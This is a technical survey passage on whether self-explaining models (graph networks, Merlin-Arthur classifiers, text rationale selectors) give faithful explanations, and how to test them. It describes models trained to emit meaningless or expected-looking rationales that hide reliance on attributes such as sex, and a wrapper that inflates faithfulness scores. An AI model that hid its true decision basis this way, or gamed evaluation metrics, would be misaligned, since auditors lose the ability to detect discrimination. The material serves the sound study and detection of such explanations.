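Researchers call graph networks that produce their own explanations "self-explainable". For several years, they have tested whether these explanations are faithful, meaning that they show what the prediction depends on. They usually change part of the graph and rerun the whole model, including the selector. An explanation is sufficient if changing the rest of the graph does not change the prediction, and necessary if changing the explanation does.

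*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) compared explanations from self-explainable GNNs with those from an uninformed baseline. The results depended heavily on the dataset, and the paper's preliminary conclusion was that it is hard to claim that these models are faithful by design.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues later showed that the answer also depends on how the graph is changed. On a synthetic dataset, GSAT ranked second of three models for sufficiency when the researchers could replace the graph outside the explanation with parts of another graph, and first when they only removed edges. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a description of how the graph was changed.

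Some tests of necessity also fail to penalise padding. One common test removes random edges from the explanation. On this test, GSAT scored 18 when the explanation contained the top 30% of edges and 21 when it contained the top 90%, although the larger explanation must include many irrelevant edges. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues instead remove the same number of edges from every explanation, based on the average graph size in the dataset. This usually leaves the important edges intact in a large explanation full of irrelevant ones, so GSAT's score fell from 54 to 34 as the explanation grew.

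They connect these tests to the idea behind DIR. Even if a model finds the subgraph whose relationship to the label is stable, it may still let the rest of the graph influence its answer, which leaves it vulnerable to changes there. This is a practical concern for GREA and GSAT, which lack the exclusion guarantee.

A small, correct rationale can also be unfaithful. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proves that, on some tasks, the smallest subgraph that identifies the class has zero faithfulness. Suppose a molecule contains two nitro groups and either is enough to label it unsafe. A size penalty favors showing only one. Removing that group doesn't change the answer, so the explanation isn't necessary, even though it is good evidence for the label. A user who wants to know how to make the molecule safe would need to see both groups.

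### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

*GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) reports the most serious findings. In one example, each graph contains red and blue nodes, and the label indicates whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also has one green and one violet node, neither connected to anything. The selector counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. The predictor only has to learn which label each selected colour stands for.

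This is label leakage through the mask, and running the predictor on the selected subgraph alone doesn't prevent it. The green and violet nodes have no neighbours, so they can't have received the counts during the updates.

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that several self-explainable designs, including GSAT, can reach the best possible loss this way if every graph contains a suitable set of nodes, one for each class. In organic molecules, a carbon atom and a hydrogen atom could often serve as these nodes.

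The researchers then deliberately trained models to select meaningless explanations. They chose one for each class, such as background pixels for digits or punctuation for film reviews, and added a loss that rewarded the selector for choosing it. The table shows accuracy before and after this training, and how closely the resulting explanations matched the chosen ones.

| Data | Model | Normal accuracy (%) | Accuracy after manipulation (%) | Match with chosen explanation (F1, %) |
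|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |
| | DIR | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Digits as graphs | GSAT | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.6 |
| | DIR | 41.8 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| Molecules that may cause mutations | GSAT | 80.6 | 79.6 | 95.0 |
| | DIR | 76.1 | 77.5 | 92.6 |
| Film reviews as graphs | GSAT | 84.0 | 82.6 | 97.2 |
| | DIR | 84.3 | 82.3 | 95.8 |

A developer could use this to hide a model's reliance on a protected attribute such as gender. Accuracy would barely change, and the explanations could look sensible, because the same attack can make a model output the explanation people expect. DIR's result on digits suggests why a model might learn such a code without a developer intending it, since encoding the answer in the background more than doubled its accuracy.

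The manipulation proves only that models can learn these explanations. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues report that the explanations can also emerge in ordinary training, and that a badly chosen budget can make DIR more likely to produce them. Liu, Niu and colleagues have tested a defence against such codes on text and two graph datasets.

Existing faithfulness scores often miss the problem. The next table shows the percentage of the manipulated GSAT explanations that each test rejected.

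| Change to the graph | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything except the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Remove the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Replace the rest with parts of another graph | 3 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
| EST, which combines several kinds of change | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

The example of the coloured nodes shows how a test can go wrong. If a tester removes everything except the green node, the selector can only choose that node, so the predictor gives the same answer as before and the explanation passes as sufficient. Removing random edges doesn't reveal the problem either, because the number of red and blue nodes stays the same.

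Replacing the rest of the graph can fail for a similar reason, although it sounds stricter. Suppose the explanation is the green node, and the replacement comes from a graph whose explanation was the violet node. The replacement leaves out that violet node, so the new graph has two green nodes and no violet one. The selector can no longer signal the other answer, even if blue nodes now outnumber red ones.

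EST, the test that Azzolin, Teso and colleagues propose, is more reliable because explanations must withstand a wider range of changes. It still accepted about half of the meaningless explanations for the coloured nodes, so passing it is weak evidence that a graph model's rationale is genuine.

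## Adding a second selector that tries to mislead

Every graph contains both the green node and the violet node, so a second selector could defeat the coloured-node code by picking whichever of the two the first selector did not, making the predictor give the wrong label. L2X's one-pixel code for digits has the same weakness, because the pixel that stands for a seven is also available in every image of a three. Training the predictor against a second selector like this should make these codes useless.

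Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, explain the idea with images of boats and islands, all of which also show sea and sky:

1. The selector picks the sea in boat images and the sky in island images. The predictor learns this code and gets every label right.
2. The opponent picks the sky in a boat image, and the predictor answers "island".
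3. The predictor can't tell which selector made a selection, so it learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
4. Sea and sky no longer help the selector, so it switches to the boat or the island itself. The opponent can't find a boat in an image of an island.

For text, Chang, Zhang and colleagues had already trained an opponent to find words in negative reviews that look like evidence of a positive one, and vice versa (*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, 2019). The model in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) instead gives the unselected words to a second predictor and penalises the selector if that predictor can still identify the label.

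### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

Wäldchen and colleagues call their model a Merlin-Arthur classifier, after a protocol from theoretical computer science in which a verifier checks evidence from a prover it doesn't trust. The model has three players:

- Merlin, the selector, picks a part of the input that leads to the correct label.
- Morgana, the opponent, picks a part of the same input that leads to a wrong label.
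- Arthur, the predictor, receives one of these selections and outputs a class or "don't know".

Two rates on a test set describe how well the model works. Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selections. Soundness is the share for which Morgana's selections don't lead Arthur to a wrong class, so "don't know" counts as a success. Neither rate means much alone, because the sea-and-sky code has 100% completeness and zero soundness, and an Arthur that always answers "don't know" has the reverse.

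Arthur's training loss combines the two:

(1 − γ) · L_Merlin + γ · L_Morgana

L_Merlin is the negative logarithm of the probability that Arthur gives to the correct class on Merlin's selection. L_Morgana is the negative logarithm of the combined probability that Arthur gives to the correct class and "don't know" on Morgana's selection. Merlin makes its selection to lower L_Merlin, and Morgana makes its selection to raise L_Morgana. γ sets how much soundness matters.

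In the boat example, this loss makes Arthur rely less on the code as γ increases. Suppose Arthur gives "boat" a probability of p when it receives the sea, and gives "island" the same probability when it receives the sky. Merlin's loss is then −log p and Morgana's is −log(1 − p), so the weighted sum is lowest at p = 1 − γ. When γ is zero, p is 1 and Arthur relies on the code completely. When γ is 0.75, the value in several of the digit experiments, p is 0.25. Merlin's loss is then 1.39 for showing the sea, but almost zero for showing the boat itself.

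### What the two rates guarantee

In the boat example, the sea gives away the label only because Merlin chose it. The sea itself appears equally often in both classes.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore use a measure called precision. Take the part that Merlin selected from one image, find all the images that contain the same part, and count how many belong to the same class as the original. The average over all images is

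Pr(M) = average over y of P(x has the same class as y, given that x contains M(y))

where M(y) is Merlin's selection from image y. The sea has a precision of 0.5, and no code can raise it, because the measure ignores how often Merlin selects each part.

If the precision is Pr, a selection carries on average at least H − H_b(Pr) bits of information about the label, where H is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the selection and H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For two equally common classes, H is one bit, so a precision of 0.5 guarantees no information and a precision of 0.9 guarantees 0.53 bits.

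Measuring precision directly is rarely possible, because a large selection from a photograph will almost never appear in another photograph. The main theorem gives a lower limit that uses the error rates instead:

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B)

ε_c is Arthur's error rate on Merlin's selections, and ε_s is the rate at which Morgana makes Arthur choose a wrong class, each taken for the worse of the two classes. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one, α is Morgana's strength relative to Merlin's, and κ measures a kind of correlation in the data that can weaken the guarantee. If Merlin's selections nearly always lead Arthur to the right answer and a comparably strong Morgana can rarely mislead him, the selected parts must be good evidence, unless κ is large.

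The proof pools everything Merlin successfully shows for one class. High completeness means the pool covers nearly all of that class. High soundness means few images in the other class contain anything from the pool, because otherwise Morgana would have found it. The pool as a whole is therefore good evidence for the class, and κ limits how much worse its individual parts can be.

This table shows the guarantee for two equally common classes when both error rates are 2%.

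| κ/α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.76 bits |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.45 bits |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.30 bits |
| 50 | 0.47 | nothing |

The error rates are also measured on a limited test set. With 1,000 test images per class, the paper's formula implies that each true error rate could be up to 4.7 percentage points higher than the measured one, at 95% confidence. When κ/α is 1, this margin alone lowers the guaranteed precision from 0.96 to 0.87.

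### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues call κ the asymmetric feature correlation, and illustrate it with 14 images in two classes.

| Class | Six images | One image |
|---|---|---|
| A | One fish each, all different | All six fruits |
| B | One fruit each, all different | All six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever it can, and Arthur learns to answer A for a fish and B for a fruit. This fails on only two of the 14 images, the crowded ones, which are also the only images where Morgana can mislead Arthur. Both error rates are therefore 1/7.

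Yet no fish is evidence for class A, because each one appears in exactly one image of each class and so has a precision of 0.5. The strategy looks good because the fish are spread over six images in class A but are all in one image in class B, which Morgana can exploit only once.

κ measures this imbalance. Among the images that contain fish, any given fish appears in one-sixth of those in class A and in all of those in class B, so κ is 6. The theorem then guarantees a precision of at least

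1 − 1/7 − (6/7) / (6/7 + 6/7) = 0.36

which is consistent with the true value of 0.5. Leaving out κ would give 0.71, which is false. With 100 fish and 100 fruits instead of six, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, and the precision would still be 0.5.

Giving the unselected parts of the image to a second predictor, as *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* does with text, wouldn't solve this problem, because in the 12 images with a single item, Merlin's selection leaves nothing for that predictor to use.

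Nobody knows how to measure κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of selections available in one input. If the selector picks one column out of 11, the limit is 11. If it cuts a square of fixed size from a 784-pixel digit, the limit is roughly 784. With κ at 784, even with perfect completeness, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require Morgana to succeed on at most about one image in 7,000. If the selector can choose pixels freely, the limit is too large to be useful.

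The true κ may be much smaller. A strategy like the one for fish and fruit has to work on new images, which rules out many accidental patterns, and Wäldchen and colleagues conjecture that such patterns would be hard for Merlin to compute. This is plausible, but the guarantee then rests on an assumption about the data.

### How strong the opponent has to be

Any model looks sound if Morgana is weak, so the theorem includes α, which compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's. Among images that contain something Merlin has successfully used for a class, α compares how often Morgana gets Arthur to name that class when the class is wrong with how often Merlin does so when the class is right. Morgana doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to find the kind of selection Merlin uses about as often as Merlin does.

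Morgana can be at a disadvantage even if she has the same design as Merlin. In one constructed dataset, the images in one class have only a few non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Merlin shows all of these pixels, and Arthur checks the sum. Each of these selections also appears in an image from the other class, among many other non-zero pixels, so it is not evidence for either class. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find the few pixels with the right sum, which is a hard computational problem. She would rarely succeed and Arthur would classify perfectly, even though some of the rationales would be worthless.

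Small tables avoid this difficulty because Morgana can try every selection. For example, there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 columns. For images and graphs, the person checking the model has to decide how much computation to give Morgana. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor of a hiring system could supply their own Morgana, but the audit would show little if the company's Merlin were much stronger.

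### Hiding a column

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the method on census records of equal numbers of men and women. They trained the model to accept only men, and Merlin could show Arthur just one column. They added a penalty β for showing the "sex" column, since a company might avoid showing that column to hide discrimination.

| γ | β | Column that Merlin showed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Sex | Arthur discriminates, and the rationale shows it |
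| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | Arthur discriminates, and the rationale hides it |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | Arthur discriminates, and the rationale shows it |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other columns | Accuracy falls to 45%, close to chance |

The second row is a code, and Morgana can exploit it by showing working hours for men and education for women. Once soundness counts, Merlin can no longer both discriminate and hide it. Six popular methods for explaining ordinary networks did not prevent this kind of hiding. For each method, Wäldchen and colleagues trained a network that identified a person's sex with more than 98% accuracy while the method gave the "sex" column little weight.

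They had removed the "marital status" and "relationship" columns beforehand. With these columns restored, accuracy at the highest penalty was 71% instead of 45%, because Merlin mostly showed "relationship". This column really does reveal a person's sex, so showing it isn't a code. Correlations already in the data remain, even though an opponent can stop the selector from inventing new ones.

An opponent might also help with control-flow features. If a selector leaves out X11 on Syn4 and shows only X3 to X6, Morgana could show the same four columns in a row where formula A applies, and Arthur would often predict the wrong label. Including X11 would prevent this because Morgana can't change its value. Wäldchen and colleagues didn't test this, and their theorem assumes that each input has only one possible label, which isn't true of Syn4.

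### Handwritten digits

MNIST images are simple enough that small groups of pixels recur with the same values in many of them, so the theorem can be checked directly. One selection from a four appeared in 13 images, all fours, and one from a two appeared in 16 images, all twos.

Wäldchen and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish twos from fours and sixes from nines. They used two kinds of selector, a U-Net and an optimiser that searches for the best mask for each image in up to 200 steps. The optimiser's search requires the correct class as input, so when it acts as Merlin it can support a known decision but can't classify a new image by itself.

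The theoretical limit stayed below the measured precision throughout, which suggests that κ/α was not large. It was close to the measured value for larger selections but fell sharply for very small ones, because Arthur then tended to fail on one of the two digits and the theorem uses the error rate of the worse class. The limit was also too low when Merlin was a network and Morgana an optimiser, because Merlin had to generalise from the training images while Morgana could search each test image directly.

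Another experiment used the digits one to five to estimate how much the choice of pixels reveals beyond their content. The estimate is the uncertainty about the digit among all images that contain the selected pixels, minus the largest uncertainty compatible with Arthur's error rate. For example, if the five digits are equally common, uninformative pixels leave log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of uncertainty. If Arthur is still right 95% of the time, no more than 0.39 bits can remain, so the choice of pixels must convey at least 1.94 bits.

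Without Morgana, the error rate stayed low as the selections shrank, even though the selected content became less informative. With Morgana, the estimate of hidden information fell to zero even for small selections, but the error rate rose. This rise is useful because a builder can tell from it when the budget is too small for real evidence.

Training three players is less stable than training two. Once Arthur became hard to mislead, the Morgana network tended to diverge and was then slow to respond when Arthur developed a new weakness. Morgana's learning rate was also a hundredth of Merlin's. An optimiser avoids these problems by searching each image afresh, so it is better for the final measurement of soundness. The theorem doesn't require training to converge, so a builder can save the model at a good point and measure both rates there.

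### A bias that the selector creates

Liu, Niu and colleagues proposed a similar opponent after an odd result on beer reviews. They trained a selector with only the length and contiguity penalties, so it had no reason to look for evidence. It selected about 10% of each review. A predictor trained to judge the beer's smell from these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, which suggests that they contained little real evidence.

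The 95% did not carry over to the validation reviews, so the predictor had probably memorised quirks of the training fragments. L2X's pixel code, by contrast, worked on new images. The 58% may also be too low, because that predictor had never trained on fragments. But the selector learns from the training loss, so it gets little signal for finding better fragments if the predictor already does well on meaningless ones.

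Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a sampling bias. Suppose that 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews all contain full stops, so a full stop is no evidence of the rating. If the selector happens to pick a full stop in 600 of the positive reviews and 200 of the negative ones, 75% of the selected full stops come from positive reviews. The predictor learns this pattern, and joint training then strengthens it, as it can with pixel positions. The selector creates the correlation, so this can happen even when the original data contains no spurious correlations.

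Their method, A2I, adds an attacker to the usual pair:

1. The selector and predictor train as usual.
2. The attacker selects part of the same input, and its loss is low when the predictor gives the wrong class. If there are more than two classes, the target is a random wrong one.
3. The predictor also trains to give every class the same probability on the attacker's selections. This step doesn't change the attacker.

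The attacker can pick a full stop in a negative review to mislead a predictor that treats full stops as positive, but it usually can't find "lovely aroma" there to mislead a predictor that relies on that phrase. The even split in step 3 corresponds to Arthur's "don't know".

Some negative reviews do contain genuine praise, and the attacker may select it. Liu and colleagues calculate that the predictor would still learn to give a positive phrase a probability of

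1 − P₂ / (2P₁ + 2P₂)

of being positive, where P₁ and P₂ are the shares of positive and negative reviews that contain the phrase. The result is at least 0.75 if the phrase is at least as common in positive reviews.

This protects real evidence, but it also lets the selector use a code. For a full stop that appears in every review, P₁ and P₂ are both 1, so the predictor can still give "positive" a probability of 0.75. The selector's loss is then −log 0.75 = 0.29, compared with almost zero for a phrase that appears only in positive reviews, so A2I discourages a code without ruling it out. A Merlin-Arthur classifier with γ at 0.75 would lower that probability to 0.25.

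In practice, A2I worked better than this worst case suggests. The attacker could often flip an ordinary predictor's answers on beer reviews, but with A2I its success rate fell to about 50%, as would happen if the predictor were guessing. A2I also raised the F1 score of the rationales by 0.9 to 13.6 points in all 12 comparisons with the 2016 method on beer and hotel reviews. Each comparison used a single seed.

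### Small gains on graphs

Liu and colleagues also tested A2I on two synthetic graph datasets with planted rationales. In BA2Motifs, each graph has 25 nodes, and the label depends on whether a five-node house or a five-node ring is attached to a random base. GOODMotif has three classes. The selector picked nodes, with a budget close to the size of the planted pattern. In FR, a variant of the 2016 method, the selector and predictor share part of their network. The table gives averages over five seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

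| Data | Method | Accuracy (%) | Rationale F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs | 2016 method | 95.2 (1.9) | 36.4 (3.8) |
| | 2016 method with A2I | 95.2 (1.5) | 40.0 (2.5) |
| | FR | 96.4 (1.8) | 39.6 (5.2) |
| | FR with A2I | 96.5 (1.4) | 42.3 (3.0) |
| GOODMotif | 2016 method | 62.1 (3.1) | 43.2 (3.6) |
| | 2016 method with A2I | 63.7 (2.6) | 44.6 (2.5) |
| | FR | 64.5 (2.3) | 44.3 (3.6) |
| | FR with A2I | 66.5 (2.2) | 46.1 (3.9) |

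The most striking result is in the first row, where the unmodified text method classifies 95.2% of the BA2Motifs graphs correctly. It typically selects about five nodes, fewer than two of which belong to the pattern. For comparison, picking nodes at random would give an F1 of about 20. Two nodes can hardly distinguish a house from a ring, so the predictor must be getting the label some other way.

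A2I improves F1 slightly in all four comparisons. The gain of 3.6 points on BA2Motifs is about 1.8 standard errors and the gain of 1.4 points on GOODMotif is only 0.7 standard errors, so either could be due to chance. Even the best model on BA2Motifs selects mostly the wrong nodes. One possible reason is that an attacker only addresses codes. If information from unselected neighbours also reaches the predictor, the selector can do well with the wrong nodes without using a code, and changing the architecture would help more.

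These results don't strongly support adding an attacker to a graph model. Adding one requires a third network and makes training harder to balance. Neither Wäldchen and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared their methods with REAL-X or random replacement, which address the same problem without an attacker.

### Larger images and more classes

The original Merlin-Arthur classifier doesn't scale well to photographs. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, tried it on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They then had Merlin select concepts instead of pixels. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scores how well each photograph fits every concept in a fixed vocabulary, and Merlin selects 32 of these scores.

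| | CIFAR-100 (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary network | 81.5 | 76.0 |
| Completeness, pixels | 15.3 | 35.1 |
| Soundness, pixels | 96.3 | 99.7 |
| Completeness, concepts | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| Soundness, concepts | >99.9 | 99.9 |

The pixel version has high soundness even where it hardly classifies anything correctly, probably because Arthur mostly answers "don't know". The concept version has far higher completeness, which on CIFAR-100 exceeds the ordinary network's accuracy.

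However, selecting concept scores instead of image regions weakens the exclusion guarantee. CLIP processes the whole photograph before Merlin selects anything, so a score for "mug" may also reflect the table and the background. Arthur does not receive the unselected scores, but the selected ones may still carry information from any part of the image. Arthur also receives the exact scores, which can carry more information than the concept names a reader sees.

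The theorem doesn't certify these results either. It covers two classes, so Turan and colleagues apply it to each class against all the others. With 1,000 equally common classes, always answering "another class" is right 99.9% of the time, so the guaranteed precision must exceed 99.9% to imply any information about the label. A completeness of 67% is far too low to guarantee that for a typical class. Turan and colleagues treat the theory as motivation, because κ and α can't generally be estimated from data.

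Another experiment tested whether the opponent helps when the training data contain a misleading correlation. In one set of computer-generated scenes, an irrelevant attribute such as an object's colour goes with a class during training but not in the test. When 1% of the training images lacked this correlation, the model reached 97.1% accuracy on the test, compared with 94.8% for a similar concept model without an opponent. When every training image had the correlation, it scored 94.2%, slightly below the other model's 95.0%. Morgana can only mislead Arthur with something that appears in images of the wrong class, and without those exceptions the training data may contain no such images.

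## Checking a finished model

All the training methods described so far can still produce misleading rationales, so a finished model needs checks on examples that neither network trained on. The fixed-mask test described for graphs is worth running before computing any score, because rationale scores mean little if unselected values reach the predictor.

### Accuracy at a fixed budget

The simplest score is the predictor's accuracy when it receives only the rationale, which shows whether the selections are sufficient for that predictor. This accuracy should be compared, at the same budget, with that of a classifier that reads the full input, a predictor trained on random selections, and FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor separately.

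The budget should be the share of units the model actually selects, because models meet their targets only approximately. Dai and Goebel lowered the target for one film-review model to 9.5%, and the model still selected 10.3% of the words.

Researchers disagree about how much this score proves. Dai and Goebel call accuracy under a budget the more objective measure and object to scoring rationales by their overlap with human marks. In their example, a model reads radiology reports and bases a cancer diagnosis on the name of the hospital, because the training data are biased. A doctor would have marked the symptoms, so the rationale would score badly on overlap. But it accurately shows what the model learned, which gives the reader a reason not to trust the diagnosis.

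Liu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that accuracy is a poor measure because a predictor can do well on meaningless selections. They score rationales mainly by overlap with human marks. Their main evidence is the experiment with arbitrary fragments of beer reviews.

That experiment is inconclusive because the high accuracy was on the training reviews only, whereas Dai and Goebel measure accuracy on test data. Liu and colleagues' results on hotel reviews are more relevant. For ratings of service, the 2016 method was 97.5% accurate and its rationales had an F1 of 33.5 against human marks. Adding an attacker raised the F1 to 47.1 but lowered the accuracy to 97.0%, so the accuracy did not reflect the improvement in the rationales. A defender of accuracy could reply that words outside the marks may also predict the rating.

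That reply doesn't work where the correct evidence is known. L2X classified new digits with 96% accuracy from one background pixel, and the 2016 method classified 95% of the BA2Motifs graphs correctly while selecting mostly the wrong nodes, so Liu and colleagues are right that high accuracy can't validate a rationale. Dai and Goebel are also right that a rationale isn't necessarily wrong because it overlaps little with human marks.

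An independent evaluator, trained on randomly masked inputs, can learn correlations in the dataset but not a code that exists only between one selector and its predictor. For example, it can learn that a hospital's name predicts cancer in this dataset, because the name appears in the inputs and correlates with the diagnosis.

| What the model selects | Own accuracy | Evaluator's accuracy | Overlap with human marks |
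|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | High | High | High |
| A hospital name that predicts the diagnosis | High | High | Low |
| A meaningless unit that stands for the diagnosis | High | Low | Low |

### Reusing an ordinary classifier

Giving the rationales to an existing classifier avoids the work of training an evaluator, but missingness bias makes the result hard to interpret. A fall in accuracy may mean that the rationale lacks evidence, or only that the blanks themselves caused the classifier's errors.

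Two common scores for text use this kind of test. Sufficiency is the classifier's confidence on the rationale alone minus its confidence on the full text. Comprehensiveness is its confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the text without the rationale. Their sum is at most 1.

Hsia and colleagues raised both scores without improving any explanations. They trained a detector to tell whether an input was a full film review, a rationale on its own or a review with its rationale removed. A wrapper sent full reviews to the original classifier and, for the other two, returned whatever confidence would give the best score.

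The classifier's F1 on full reviews stayed at 92.4, but the combined score for randomly chosen words rose from −0.05 to 0.77. LIME, a popular explanation method, scored 0.37 without the wrapper. This was deliberate cheating, but it shows a weakness in the scores, which depend on how a classifier treats fragments it never receives in normal use.

The predictor in a select-then-predict model is trained on rationales, but not on what the selector leaves out. Its comprehensiveness score, which measures how much the prediction changes when the rationale is removed, can therefore reflect the unfamiliar input as well as the lost evidence.

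### Retraining on masked inputs

ROAR ("remove and retrain") trains a new classifier on the masked data so that it isn't tested on unfamiliar inputs. The usual version removes the units that an explanation ranks highest. If the new classifier's accuracy falls sharply, the explanation counts as good.

However, the new classifier can learn from the mask itself. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and removing the object leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained classifier can still answer perfectly by using the hole, so ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

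They split what the new classifier can learn into three terms:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

Here C is the class, M is the mask, x′ is the image after removal and filling, and I measures shared information. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values, which ROAR is supposed to measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third cancels some of the mask's information if the filling hides the mask. If the blank is recognisable, the image reveals the mask, so the third term is zero. In the left-or-right example, the only information about the class is one bit in the mask.

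Testers can also reverse ROAR by training a new classifier on only the selected units. This is worse for detecting label leakage because, as Jethani and colleagues point out, the new classifier can learn any code in the selections. Given L2X's single pixels, it would have the same input as L2X's own predictor and could presumably reach a similar accuracy.

ROAR can give a high score to an incomplete selection even when the mask reveals nothing about the label. Puli and colleagues give an example with three fair coins, a, b and c. If c shows heads, the label copies a 90% of the time. Otherwise, it copies b 90% of the time. A selector uses c to determine which coin is relevant, then selects only that coin. Once that coin is removed, the other two contain no information about the label, so ROAR gives the selection a perfect score even though it always omits c, the control-flow feature.

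Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD, estimates each removed pixel from its neighbours and adds noise, which makes the mask harder to recognise. It then uses the original classifier without retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) likewise says this filling keeps the mask from revealing the class.

ROAD is still in use. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applies it to three image classifiers and repeats each test with three random seeds. ROAD works better for small removals than for a select-then-predict model's masks. When 85% of an image is missing, most of the missing pixels have no original neighbours, so the filling is likely to be a visible blur.

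Rong and colleagues' second term also suggests an extra check that takes little compute. One can train a small classifier on the masks alone, without any values, and test it on new examples. High accuracy means the masks could reveal the label, but it doesn't prove leakage, because masks that select real evidence also differ between classes when the evidence is in different places.

### The independent evaluator's score

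The independent evaluator avoids the main problems of both shortcuts, but it needs checking too. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues first confirm that the evaluator matches an ordinary classifier on full inputs. They then give it the top 1% of the units, the top 2% and so on, and plot its performance as an inclusion curve. The curve might show, for example, that 10% of the units are enough for 90% of the full accuracy.

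The score on full inputs also sets an upper limit. Jethani and colleagues prove that, with a perfect evaluator, a selector that doesn't receive the true label can't make selections that predict the label better on average than the full input does. A selector that receives the label can exceed this limit.

Suppose a patient has three independent tests, each of which gives the right diagnosis 70% of the time, and the two possible diagnoses are equally common. A reader who goes with the majority of the three is right 78.4% of the time. Now suppose a selector that knows the diagnosis shows the reader only one test, choosing one that agrees with the diagnosis whenever possible. Because the selector hides the contrary evidence, the reader is wrong only when all three tests are wrong, and so is right 97.3% of the time.

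Jethani and colleagues found this pattern on heart recordings, retinal photographs and hospital notes. When they gave the true label to methods that explain one class at a time, many of the selections scored higher than the full input on all three datasets. Two methods that didn't receive the label also scored slightly higher than the full input on one dataset each. This couldn't happen with a perfect evaluator, so the small excess shows roughly how large the evaluator's errors are.

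An ordinary selector can still make a prediction look too certain by guessing the label and leaving out evidence against its guess. If only two of the three tests agree, the probability of their label appears to be 84% when just those two are shown, but it is 70% given all three. Comparing the predictor's confidence with that of a full-input classifier would reveal this overconfidence.

Inclusion curves need a ranking of the units, but one ranking can't be best at every budget. Jethani and colleagues describe an example with three features. The first two predict the label perfectly together but poorly apart, and the third is nearly perfect alone, so the best single feature is the third but the best pair is the first two. A select-then-predict model should therefore be judged mainly on the masks it produces.

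Training against random masks doesn't guarantee good selections either. REAL-X had the highest average score of ten methods on the heart recordings and the second lowest on the retinal photographs. On the hospital notes, it failed to train with any of the five penalty weights the researchers tried.

### When the choice adds information

The evaluator measures how well the selected values predict the label. Puli and colleagues define the remaining problem directly. A selection encodes the label if the fact that the selector chose those units adds information about the label beyond the units' values:

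P(y | values of the selected units, the selector chose them) ≠ P(y | values of the selected units)

The definition requires this to happen for selections that occur with nonzero probability. L2X's selections of background pixels meet the definition, because the pixels' values give no information about the digit but the choice of pixel identifies it. A selector that always picks the same units can't encode anything, although its selections may be useless.

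The definition also covers selections that look like real evidence. In the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a selector might use "not great" to classify the review as negative, then select "terrible". That word often appears in negative reviews, but here it describes the day. Hsia and colleagues' method also decides first and then picks typical words, so it counts as encoding even when its selections pass the evaluation.

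Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a test. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to selections that don't encode. A strong detector ranks every selection that doesn't encode above every one that does. They prove that ROAR meets neither standard and that EVAL-X, the evaluator's score, meets only the weak one. Their own test, STRIPE-X, meets the strong one if the weight α is large enough:

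STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information that the choice adds)

EVAL-X here is the average log probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label, so higher is better and 0 is perfect. For the three coins, everything can be calculated exactly. The table uses α = 20, as Puli and colleagues did in their experiments.

| Selection | EVAL-X | Added information | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin c and the relevant coin | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
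| The relevant coin only | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.48 |
| Always coin a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always coin c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X scores the second row higher than the third, although only the second encodes. STRIPE-X reverses that order. With two equally common labels, a selection that doesn't encode can't score below −0.69, the score for guessing, so a lower score suggests encoding.

STRIPE-X is a strong detector, but its ranking isn't always the one a builder wants. It ranks "always coin c", which is useless for prediction, above the relevant coin, which is useful but incomplete. The two parts of its score are more informative separately than summed.

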